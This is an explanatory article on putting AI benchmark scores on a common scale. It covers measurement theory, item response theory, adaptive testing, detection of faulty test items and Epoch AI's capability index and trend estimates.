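# Putting AI evaluation scores on a common scale: shared units, IQ-style scores and observational scaling laws

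## What does it mean to put AI scores on a common scale?

A common scale for AI evaluation is a single numerical line on which researchers can place AI models that have taken different tests, called benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) also requires that a community of researchers has adopted the test as a shared way of comparing methods. A benchmark usually gives each model one score, the percentage of items it got right.

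Stanford University's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, lists 84 benchmarks with more than 4.5 million items in total, ranging from Japanese medical licensing exams to real bug reports that a model has to fix. A score of 70% on one benchmark has no fixed relation to a score of 70% on another, and a common scale is meant to provide one.

Several groups want AI scores on a common scale. AI companies run benchmarks throughout development to check a model's performance often, as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes. People who follow AI progress over many years need a measure that outlasts any one test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built one at the research group Epoch AI, with co-authors from Google DeepMind, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used it to forecast future capabilities and to estimate how quickly training methods become more efficient.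 Perrier (2025) argues in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that regulators and auditors also need such a scale. They would like to set licensing thresholds and apply engineering's quantitative risk tools, which only work on numbers with known mathematical properties.

### Why percentages do not compare

Take four imaginary models, A to D, and three imaginary mathematics benchmarks.

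| Model | School maths | Competition maths | Research maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 2% | not tested |
| B | 88% | 27% | not tested |
| C | 98% | 73% | 12% |
| D | not tested | 95% | 50% |

The benchmarks differ in difficulty. B scores 88% on school maths and D scores 50% on research maths, but D is clearly the stronger model, because it leads by 95% to 27% on the one benchmark both were tested on. Real scores also vary with difficulty. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems.

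Averaging does not help, because the models took different tests. C beat B by 10 points on school maths and by 46 on competition maths, but C's three scores average 61% and B's two average 57.5%. C's average is that low only because it also took the research problems. Missing scores are normal. Ho and colleagues worked with 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, even after dropping the models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The gaps are not random either. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that grows over time, older models ran on 713 or 880 problems and newer ones on all 1,055, according to the Stanford chapter.

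Percentage scores also distort comparisons near the bottom and top of a test's range. On school maths, the gain from A to B is 61 points and the gain from B to C is 10. On competition maths the gains are 25 and 46, so which improvement looks bigger depends on the test. School maths leaves little room to score above B, and competition maths is so hard for A that it scores close to zero. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, would both score 0% on the research-level problems of FrontierMath although GPT-2 is substantially more capable, and that the much later o1 and o3 would both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. The lowest and highest realistic scores aren't always 0% and 100%. Blind guessing earns about 25% on four-option questions, and mistakes in the answer key can hold even an excellent model below full marks.

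Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models on each of 60 text benchmarks with the gap they would expect from measurement noise. They rated 29 of the benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated.

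That "about half" is a rough figure. The index measures how close the top models' scores are to each other, but not whether they are near the maximum, so a benchmark where the top models cluster at a low score also counts as saturated. The ratings also depend on the index's settings. When Akhtar and colleagues changed the weight given to test size, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although their order from least to most saturated barely changed.

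### Order, equal steps and a true zero

A common scale could mean several things, depending on how much information its numbers must convey. The standard vocabulary comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information.

An ordinal scale shows only the order of the things it ranks. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest, but any other increasing numbers would work as well. The distance from 9 to 10 has no particular relation to the distance from 1 to 2.

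An interval scale also has equal steps. On the Celsius scale, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. But the zero is a convention, set at the freezing point of water, so ratios are meaningless. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the two objects are at about 333 and 303, so the first is about 10% hotter.

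A ratio scale, such as kelvin or metres, adds a true zero. Zero metres means no length, so a six-metre plank is twice as long as a three-metre plank, and that ratio is the same in inches.

Each kind of claim about AI needs at least one of these.

| Claim | What the scale must have | Comparable everyday claim |
|---|---|---|
| "D is better than C" | order | this stone is harder than that one |
| "Progress doubled this year" | equal steps | it warmed twice as much today as yesterday |
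| "D is twice as capable as C" | a true zero | this plank is twice as long as that one |

The middle row doesn't need a true zero, even though it contains the word "doubled", because it compares two differences, and the zero point cancels when you subtract. A rise from 20 to 40 °C is twice a rise from 10 to 20 °C, and the same holds in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 and 18 degrees.

A percentage score meets all three requirements as long as it only counts correct answers, since twenty correct answers are twice as many as ten. The difficulty starts when someone reads the count as an amount of ability. For that use, Stevens's own later table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as only ordinal. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores can support a loose ranking of models or record that a milestone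 has passed, but are a poor basis for announcing that AI is "more than halfway" to superhuman coding. The designer may have included many items of one difficulty, so that a small gain in skill at that level produces a large jump in the score. Psychologists have long compromised by using ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones, which Stevens considered a useful way to assess intelligence.

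### Latent ability and the logistic curve

Researchers infer a model's latent ability from its scores. They cannot observe this ability, but they assume it causes the scores. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, compare this with a mercury thermometer. The height of the mercury is a score, and people accept it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat. AI evaluation mostly lacks a similar understanding of how ability produces scores, so when GPT-4 gets 86% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and a Claude model gets 84%, GPT-4 does not necessarily have more of some underlying ability.

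The most common bridge from scores to latent ability runs through log-odds. If a model has a chance *p* of success, its odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and its log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

At 73% the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the logarithm of 2.7 is 1. The logistic curve does the reverse and turns a log-odds value *x* back into a probability:

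*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

| Log-odds | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 to 1 | 27% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

Every step of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In percentage points, the steps get smaller towards the ends. Going from 0 to 1 adds 23 points, while going from 2 to 4 adds only 10. The curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and nearly level near 0% and 100%.

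In log-odds, the move from A to B in the invented table is a gain of 3 on both school maths (from −1 to 2) and competition maths (from about −4 to −1). The move from B to C is a gain of about 2 on both. In percentages, A to B was the larger improvement on school maths, but B to C was larger on competition maths. The log-odds gains match this neatly because the invented scores come from a logistic curve. Real scores scatter around such curves, and the steepness of the curve differs between benchmarks.

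The log-odds of success depend on the test as well as the model, so a scale also needs an estimate of how hard each test is. In the simplest case, the log-odds equal the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. Item response theory, a branch of educational statistics, estimates both together. The logistic shape is an assumption. Ho and colleagues adopted it because they expected scores to rise roughly linearly with capability except where a benchmark is far too easy or far too hard, and an S-curve is a smooth version of that pattern. It is disputed whether equal steps in log-odds are equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, holds that no existing measure of AI has equal steps in that sense.

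### Construct validity

A scale could have regular steps and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where testers needed a way to judge tests of things like personality that nobody can verify directly. Nobody can directly verify "reasoning" in a language model either.

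One way to check what a benchmark measures is to see which scores correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of MATH and FrontierMath, two mathematics benchmarks. If they measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other (convergent validity), and MATH should correlate more strongly with FrontierMath than with a geography quiz (discriminant validity). If MATH correlates just as strongly with the geography quiz, there is little reason to think it measures anything specifically mathematical, and it may instead measure a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

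Truong and Koyejo follow the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test of an attribute is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. On this stricter view, a test is either valid or not, and correlations are only evidence of validity. If "general capability" is not a single attribute that exists, then no test can validly measure it, even if a single scale fits the scores well.

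### The candidate units

There are serious proposals for five units. One is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. Larger models built to the same recipe take more compute to train and tend to score higher. In Epoch AI's data, the versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 17%, 34%, 42% and 70% on GSM8K.

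- **Log-odds of success:** a model's ability is its log-odds of solving an item of some reference difficulty.
- **Human working time:** ability is the length of task, in the time that a skilled person needs for it, at which the model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%.
- **Position among people:** ability is the model's place within a human population, as with IQ, where 100 is the average.
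- **Level of task demand:** graders rate how much of a given skill each task requires, and ability is the level of demand at which the model still has an even chance of success.
- **Equivalent training compute:** ability is the amount of training compute that a reference family of models would need in order to match the model's scores.

Working time and training compute have true zeros, so it makes sense to say that a figure in hours or FLOPs has doubled, but ability may not have doubled with it. A model that completes tasks twice as long is twice as capable only if ability grows in proportion to task length, and checking that would require an independent measure of ability.

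## How does item response theory place models and questions on one line?

Chess ratings put players on one scale, much as a common scale would for AI models. Arpad Elo's system converts the difference between two ratings into odds of winning. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and a 200-point lead means about 3.2 to 1, or a 76% chance of winning if draws count as half a win.

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, states the same idea in log-odds:

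log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B

Log-odds add along a chain of opponents, so the odds multiply. If A's odds of beating B are 3 to 1 and B's odds of beating C are 2 to 1, the model predicts that A's odds of beating C are 6 to 1, even if A and C have never met. One list of ratings can therefore cover thousands of players, most of whom have never played each other.

Elo's method fits this model one game at a time, as the textbook chapter from Stanford University explains. After each game, it subtracts the player's predicted chance of winning from the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), multiplies the difference by a fixed step, and adds that to the player's rating. With a step of 20 points, a player with a 76% chance of winning gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a loss.

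### An item as the opponent

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the same equation for tests in 1960. The opponent is now an item, and the test-taker wins by answering it correctly:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) note in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* that the two statistical models are formally equivalent, with the item's difficulty replacing the opponent's ability. Items therefore sit on the same line as the AI models. An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2.

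In the Rasch model, one step of ability adds the same log-odds on every item, easy or hard.

| | Item of difficulty 0 | Item of difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 1 | 73% (odds 2.72) | 12% (odds 0.14) |
| Model with ability 2 | 88% (odds 7.39) | 27% (odds 0.37) |

The stronger model's odds are about 2.7 times the weaker one's in both columns. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, derives the general result that an item's difficulty cancels when you divide one model's odds by another's. So you can estimate a model's ability from any set of items whose difficulties you know, and an item's difficulty from any sample of models.

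The Rasch model also justifies using the ordinary percentage score to compare models that took the same items, because their estimated ability depends only on how many they got right. A model that solves the seven easiest items out of ten gets the same ability estimate as one that solves seven of mixed difficulty. This is because, in the probability of the whole set of answers, ability is combined with the answers only through the product ability × number correct. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter also gives the converse. If the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty, and the total score holds all the information about ability, then the curve has to be logistic.

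### Chat leaderboards

Chatbot leaderboards use the pairwise form directly. On Chatbot Arena, a person types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Stanford catalogue reports more than 140,000 such comparisons. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes gives each chatbot one score. The method needs no answer key, so it works for requests with no right or wrong answer, such as "write a toast for my sister's wedding".

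The rating measures which answers voters prefer, and those may not be the correct ones. The equation also has no term for the prompt, so if a model wins most votes on code and loses most votes on poetry, its rating depends on how many people asked for each. Because the line contains only models and no items, a rating indicates how often a model should win against the others, but not what it can do. Truong and colleagues add that the leaderboards don't yet make full use of the link to the Rasch model, which could supply better error margins and a way to choose the most informative pairings.

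### Slopes, guessing and several abilities

Some items separate strong models from weak ones much more sharply than others. The two-parameter model gives each item a slope, also called its discrimination:

log-odds of a correct answer = slope × (ability − difficulty)

On a question of difficulty 0, raising a model's ability from 0 to 1 raises its chance of answering correctly from 50% to 88% if the slope is 2, but only to 62% if the slope is 0.5. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) notes that questions with steep slopes amplify differences between models, while those with flat slopes give limited signal.

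When items have different slopes, a one-step lead in ability adds more to the log-odds of a right answer on some items than on others, such as 2 on one and 0.5 on another. Which item is harder can also depend on the model's ability. Suppose one item has difficulty 0 and slope 2, and another has difficulty 0.5 and slope 0.5. A model with an ability of −1 gets the first right 12% of the time and the second 32% of the time, while a model with an ability of 2 gets them right 98% and 68% of the time. The total score is also no longer enough to estimate ability, because steep items count for more. Two models that each get seven out of ten items right can have different estimated abilities.

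*Psychometric Modeling with IRT*, a set of online teaching materials, describes two traditions in item response theory. The Rasch tradition holds that measurement requires a clean separation of ability from difficulty. The other, which goes back to Frederic Lord and Allan Birnbaum, uses the theory as a flexible set of tools for building efficient tests. If an item's slope differs too much from the others, a Rasch analyst would drop the item, while someone in the second tradition would add a parameter to the model. AI evaluation has mostly followed the second tradition. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, observe that recent applications largely use two or three parameters.

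The third parameter is for guessing:

chance = guessing rate + (1 − guessing rate) × logistic(slope × (ability − difficulty))

With four options and blind guessing, the guessing rate is 25%, so a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time. The fitted guessing rate can fall below 25% if a tempting wrong option attracts weak models. Some researchers add a fourth parameter, a ceiling below 100%, to allow for careless mistakes by strong test-takers.

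All of these versions put every model on a single line. Multidimensional item response theory gives each model several abilities, and gives each item a weight for each of them:

log-odds = slope × (weight 1 × ability 1 + weight 2 × ability 2 − difficulty)

Suppose one model has an ability of 2 in maths and 0 in coding, and another has 0 in maths and 2 in coding. On a pure maths item of difficulty 0 and slope 1, they succeed 88% and 50% of the time, and on an equivalent coding item the figures reverse. One ability score per model cannot reproduce this reversal, because when all slopes are positive, the model with the higher score is more likely to succeed on every item. Giving each model several abilities fits more data but no longer places the models on one line. Putting them back on one line requires someone to decide how much maths and coding each count.

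### Linking two tests

Linking places different tests on one scale through shared test-takers or shared items. In this invented example, models A and C share no items.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | not tested |
| Model B | 50% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 50% |

Assume that every slope is 1 and that all the items within a test are equally hard.

1. B scores 50% on test 1, which is a log-odds of 0. The difficulty of test 1 therefore equals B's ability.
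2. A scores 73% on test 1, a log-odds of 1. A's ability is 1 above the difficulty of test 1, and so 1 above B.
3. B scores 27% on test 2, a log-odds of −1. The difficulty of test 2 is 1 above B.
4. C scores 50% on test 2, so C's ability equals the difficulty of test 2, which is also 1 above B.

A and C are both one step above B, so they have equal ability. The fit also predicts the missing scores, which are 50% for A on test 2 and 73% for C on test 1.

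This link is fragile. Four scores determine four gaps exactly, so the numbers would fit perfectly even if the assumptions were false. Checking them would require running A on test 2 or C on test 1. Sampling error also accumulates along the chain. With 100 items per test, each of the four log-odds has a standard error of a little over 0.2, and the standard error of the gap between A and C is about 0.43. The data would be compatible with either model being 0.8 ahead. Running more models on both tests would narrow that range.

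The ranking also depends on the tests having equal slopes. If test 2 had a slope of 2, B's score of 27% would place the test only half a step above B. C would then also be half a step above B, and A would be stronger than C. The table doesn't show which slope is right.

### The zero and the unit

The linking example gives only the gaps between positions on the line. If B's ability is set to 0, A and C are at 1. If it is set to 100, A and C are at 101, the difficulties of both tests also rise by 100, and every predicted score stays the same. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged.

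Whoever builds the scale has to choose its zero point and its unit. The Rasch model sets all slopes to 1, which makes the unit one logit. Chess ratings use 400 points for odds of 10 to 1, or about 174 points per logit. Land and Bikel, who fitted 114 models, pulled the average ability in their sample towards 0 and the standard deviation towards 1. *From Static Benchmarks to Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains that on this kind of scale, an ability of 1.6 means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the models used for the fit. If you add stronger models and refit the scale, the same model's ability score falls even though its answers haven't changed.

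A model at 2 is therefore not twice as able as a model at 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index also needs such conventions, but no convention settles whether equal steps in logits are equal gains in ability.

### Where the assumptions strain

Linking relies on each item having the same difficulty for every AI model. Truong and colleagues call the resulting invariance an aspiration, which holds only if the item response model fits the data. AI models differ in architecture, training data and training method, probably more than human examinees differ from one another. An item can be easier for one family of models than for another of the same overall ability.

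Contamination, where test items or their answers end up in a model's training data, directly violates the assumptions of item response theory. Suppose B in the linking example had seen some of the answers to test 1 and scored 73% on it instead of 50%. Test 1's difficulty would then appear to be one step below B's ability. A, who also scored 73%, would appear level with B, and C would appear one step better than A. A's estimate would be wrong even though A had seen none of the answers, because A is connected to the rest of the scale only through B's score.

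The other assumption is that, given a model's ability, its answers are independent. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter lists ways shared context breaks this, such as several items about one reading passage or the same worked examples in every prompt. If ten items depend on one passage, one misreading can make all ten answers wrong, but the fit treats them as ten separate pieces of evidence, so its error estimate is too small.

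Both assumptions hold even less well for agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps, for instance by browsing websites or editing code. The software around the model, called a scaffold, controls its tools and its recovery from errors, so the estimated ability belongs to the model and scaffold together. The difficulty of a long task can also depend on what the agent did earlier in it. Truong and colleagues remark that on multi-step work, even what counts as a separate item with a right-or-wrong outcome becomes ambiguous.

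A model can also change while keeping the same name. Truong and colleagues show that a safety score for GPT-3.5, estimated with item response theory, fell by 0.97 between the June and November 2023 versions. If a link between two sets of test results treated these versions as the same model, that drop would carry over into the score of every model on the other side of the link.

### Adaptive testing

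Once the difficulties and slopes of a stock of items are known, a new model doesn't have to answer all of them. Human exams such as the GRE have worked this way for years. The procedure has a few steps:

1. Estimate the items' parameters from the answers of earlier models, then freeze them.
2. Start the new model at a typical ability.
3. Give it the item that is most informative at the current estimate.
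4. Update the estimate and repeat until the error is small enough.

Zhuang and colleagues compare adaptive testing to binary search. If a model fails an item of difficulty 0.8 and solves one of 0.6, its ability is probably between the two, so testing it on much harder or easier items would waste effort.

In the two-parameter model, an item's information is slope² × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success, and it peaks at *p* = 50%. An item at 50% gives about as much information as 13 items of the same slope at 98%. The variance of an unbiased estimate can't be smaller than 1 divided by the total information, so a standard error of 0.3 requires about 44 items with slope 1 and *p* = 50%, or about 11 if the slope is 2.

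Adaptive selection can greatly shorten an evaluation. Zhuang and colleagues report that running one model through HELM, a broad Stanford test suite, takes over 4,000 GPU hours or $10,000 in fees. Truong and colleagues describe a study of 172 language models on 22 benchmarks in which adaptive selection estimated benchmark accuracy to within 2% using 1–18% of the items. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark with 4,985 items, about 31 chosen items gave a reliability of 95%, which 50 random items did not reach. These savings depend on the frozen parameters still being right for the new model. Those parameters are most likely to be wrong for models trained in new ways, which are also the models people most want to test.

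### Judging a scale by what it predicts

A scale can fit existing scores well but predict new ones poorly. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) judge methods by how efficiently they predict a new model's accuracy on tasks it hasn't taken. They built a dataset, WILD, in which 65 models from 26 organisations each answered all 109,564 items, which cover 163 tasks from 27 benchmarks.

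Each of 20 random splits set aside 55 models for fitting and 10 for testing. The fit used all the answers from the 55. For each of the other 10, the method used a limited number of answers on some tasks to predict the model's accuracy on the other tasks.

The best method combined adaptive item selection with a multidimensional model, in which one general ability affects performance on every item and a few others affect performance on some. Its average error over 112 unseen tasks was below 7 percentage points after 16 answers and below 6 after 128, so eight times as much testing reduced the error by roughly one point.

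Counting items understates the differences in how much text they use. With GPT-4o, an item about finding errors in tables used on average 60 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an MMLU question on world religions. When Krumdick and colleagues chose items by their information divided by their expected length in tokens, the text needed to get the error down to 7 points fell from 141,000 tokens to 22,000. Picking the shortest items worked much worse.

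They also compared the models on an easier task, predicting the score on one benchmark from a few of its own items. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Model | 2 items | 16 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | 11.8 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| Two-parameter | 8.9 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Multidimensional | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 |

The slope parameter helps a lot when there are few items and hardly at all when there are 128. Part of its advantage probably comes from identifying items with steep slopes, since each method selected items in its own best way. Modeling several abilities instead of one adds almost nothing within one benchmark. It matters more across tasks, where the two-parameter model did about as well as the model with several abilities only up to about 32 items when each method had to choose all its items in advance.

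The "unseen" tasks were unseen only by the new model. The other 55 models had already answered them, so the method can't forecast results on a benchmark that nobody has run. The tasks were also divided at random, so an unseen MMLU-Pro subject could have had related subjects among the seen ones, which makes prediction easier. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now include the strongest systems. A check on one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found no significant loss of accuracy over 16 tasks. This is encouraging but limited evidence, and WILD has few long tasks of the kind agents do.

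### Faulty items

Fitting items one by one also exposes the bad ones. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, distinguish four faults: a wrong answer key, bad grading, ambiguity, and testing something other than the intended skill. With any of these faults, success on the item stops rising with success on the others. If the key is wrong, stronger models may do worse, which gives the item a negative slope. Zhuang and colleagues cite an example from SQuAD, a reading test, where the question is "Why did demand for rentals decrease?" and the answer key says that demand for higher quality housing increased.

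Land and Bikel built a detector for wrong answer keys from the ceiling parameter. They fitted each item twice, once assuming that a very strong model would always match the answer key and once assuming that it never would, and flagged the items that the second fit explained better. They collected 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and dropped those where the models' most common answer was tied or invalid, or where every generative model gave the same answer, which left 19,164. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were judged mislabeled. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% were judged either mislabeled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. In one item, the answer marked correct claims that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. The verdicts came mostly from GPT-5.4 weighing the judgments of several strong models, not from human experts. Both the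 detector and the verdicts therefore rely on agreement among strong models, so the 95% may be somewhat too high.

On the flagged items, Skywork-Reward V2, a model that scores other models' answers, agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel think that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them, but they can't tell which from their data.

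Hardy and colleagues look for bad items without fitting an ability curve. For each pair of items, they measure how well a never-decreasing curve predicts the answers to one from the answers to the other, counting reversed relationships as negative. Items with a low average across their pairs are suspect. On a set of school maths items, this measure ranked a random bad item as more suspect than a random good one 91% of the time, against 71% for the slope in the two-parameter model. The two tied at 87% on GSM8K, and the new measure led by only 86% to 84% on MMLU. This simple screen seems to do at least as well as the full model here, though some of the "bad item" labels came from earlier statistical screening, which would favour statistical methods in general.

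It is less clear how much faulty items distort rankings. Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8% of GSM8K items contain errors, including grading that accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". After removing the faulty items, they show DeepSeek-R1 rising from ninth to second among 11 models, with its score increasing from 80.9% to 94.6%. Removing items can't account for the whole increase, because the score would reach at most 88.7% even if the model had got every removed item wrong. Either the grading also changed or the figures contain a mistake, so the size of the jump should be treated with caution.

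### Releasing the answers

None of these checks can be done with only a percentage score for each benchmark. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish the items, the test conditions, and each model's response and score. Its archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

One analysis of that archive looked at a deduction test from the bAbI benchmark that asks which animals fear which. The items fell into three groups according to which models solved them, and the groups matched the items' correct answers. Every item whose answer was "sheep" was in one group, and nearly every "wolf" item was in another. Scores on the test therefore partly reflect which animal a model tends to name, and an overall percentage would hide that.

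One objection is that publishing test items makes contamination worse. The paper replies that a public record lets developers filter known items out of their training data and lets outsiders investigate suspected leaks, and that evaluators can delay a release or restrict access to it. That seems right for old benchmarks, but less so for a new one that is valuable because nobody has seen it. The extra work is limited to formatting, checking and storing the responses, which already exist once a test has run.

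Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define dangerous capabilities by their own thresholds. The Stanford University chapter suggests that item response theory could link those thresholds on one scale, which would matter for policy. This would require item-level data from studies of how much AI helps people attempt dangerous tasks, and the chapter found no study on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that releases such data.

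## How are separate benchmarks joined into one index?

Ho and colleagues adapted item response theory to work with only overall percentage scores by treating each benchmark as one large item. This let them include many tests whose individual answers nobody has released, and so cover a longer period than item-level studies could.

Their equation is the two-parameter model with benchmarks in place of items:

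expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is the logistic curve, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which depends on how much its items vary in difficulty. If the items are about equally hard, the curve is steep, because models go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them within a narrow range of capability. A mixture of easy and very hard items gives a shallow curve.

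The equation includes neither dates nor training compute, so any steady rise in capability with either is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

### Fitting the curves

The scores came from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results. Epoch ran five of the benchmarks itself with a consistent setup and took the other results from outside sources, whose setups vary. Ho and colleagues left out systems built around one benchmark, such as the many special scaffolds for the programming test SWE-bench Verified, because such systems would look more capable than they are.

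With 179 models and 38 benchmarks there are 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes to find. Two of these 255 numbers are fixed by convention, which leaves 253 to estimate from 1,324 scores, or about five scores for each. The fit takes a few seconds:

1. Set every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1.
2. Predict each of the 1,324 scores from the equation, and square the difference between each prediction and the real score.
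3. Adjust all the numbers together until the sum of the squares is as small as possible. A small penalty on large values keeps numbers that rest on little data from running to extremes.
4. Choose the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, the easy common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

One unit of capability is therefore one logit on WinoGrande. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. Their expected WinoGrande scores are 83% and 93%, a modest gap for two models so far apart in capability, and most of the evidence for the difference comes from the harder benchmarks. Switching to another anchor benchmark changed the estimated capabilities very little.

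### How well one number predicts the scores

Ho and colleagues compared the predicted scores with the real ones using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. R² averaged 0.71 across benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 across those with more than 40. They also hid a tenth of the scores at a time and predicted them from the rest, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to give a rough estimate of a missing score, but not to tell which of two closely matched models is better on a particular test.

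A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted the hidden scores as well as the logistic S-curve did (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). The S-curve is a reasonable choice, but these data do not show that it is better than the straight line.

Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability predicts. Several Claude models do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models do better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise for different things, a difference that a single number cannot express.

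### Growth at the frontier

Among models that set a new record at release, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 units is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, each time leaving out a random subset of the benchmarks, and the median rate was 0.54, so the trend does not depend on any small group of benchmarks.

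The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is four or five months of progress at this rate. Extending the line gives a capability of around 4.4 by October 2028. Its makers call this forecast naive because it ignores the causes of the trend. When they tested the method on past data, a line fitted up to September 2024 slightly underestimated capability over the following year, when reasoning models arrived.

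### How fast training gets cheaper

The capability scale also helps with a question that short-lived benchmarks handle badly, which is how much better training methods have become. Algorithmic progress here means a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Better methods and bigger training runs arrived together, so the two effects are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues write capability as

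C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the training recipe. Within a model family the recipe stays the same, so the slope of capability against compute gives k. Three families had enough data: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units.

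With k known, each model's b can be calculated from its capability and compute. Among record-setting models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To hold capability fixed as b rises, ln(F) has to fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, each year, and e^1.77 is about 6. Reaching a given capability therefore took roughly a sixth as much training compute as the year before. The remaining 0.25 units or so of yearly growth would come from training runs growing about four or five times larger each year.

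The estimated 6-fold yearly gain has a very wide range, from 1 to 50. Small errors in k cause large errors in the estimate because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The LLaMA 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a 4-fold yearly gain, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and a 20-fold gain. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it.

Their other methods disagree by about as much. Estimating k from all models at once, which attributes some of the gains from better recipes to compute, gives 2.7-fold a year. A regression on release date and compute gives 20-fold. Looking directly for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute gives anything from 2-fold to 400-fold. They use GPT-5 to show how fragile this last approach is. It came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar capability and around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated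 over a year, that would be a gain of 5 to the power of 12. The calculation is better evidence for a gain of several-fold a year than for 6-fold specifically. It also assumes that k is the same for small and enormous training runs, which the data are too thin to test.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a live version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the same curve with more data, a different fitting method and numbers that are easier to read. Google DeepMind funded the paper, but the index is an independent product, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

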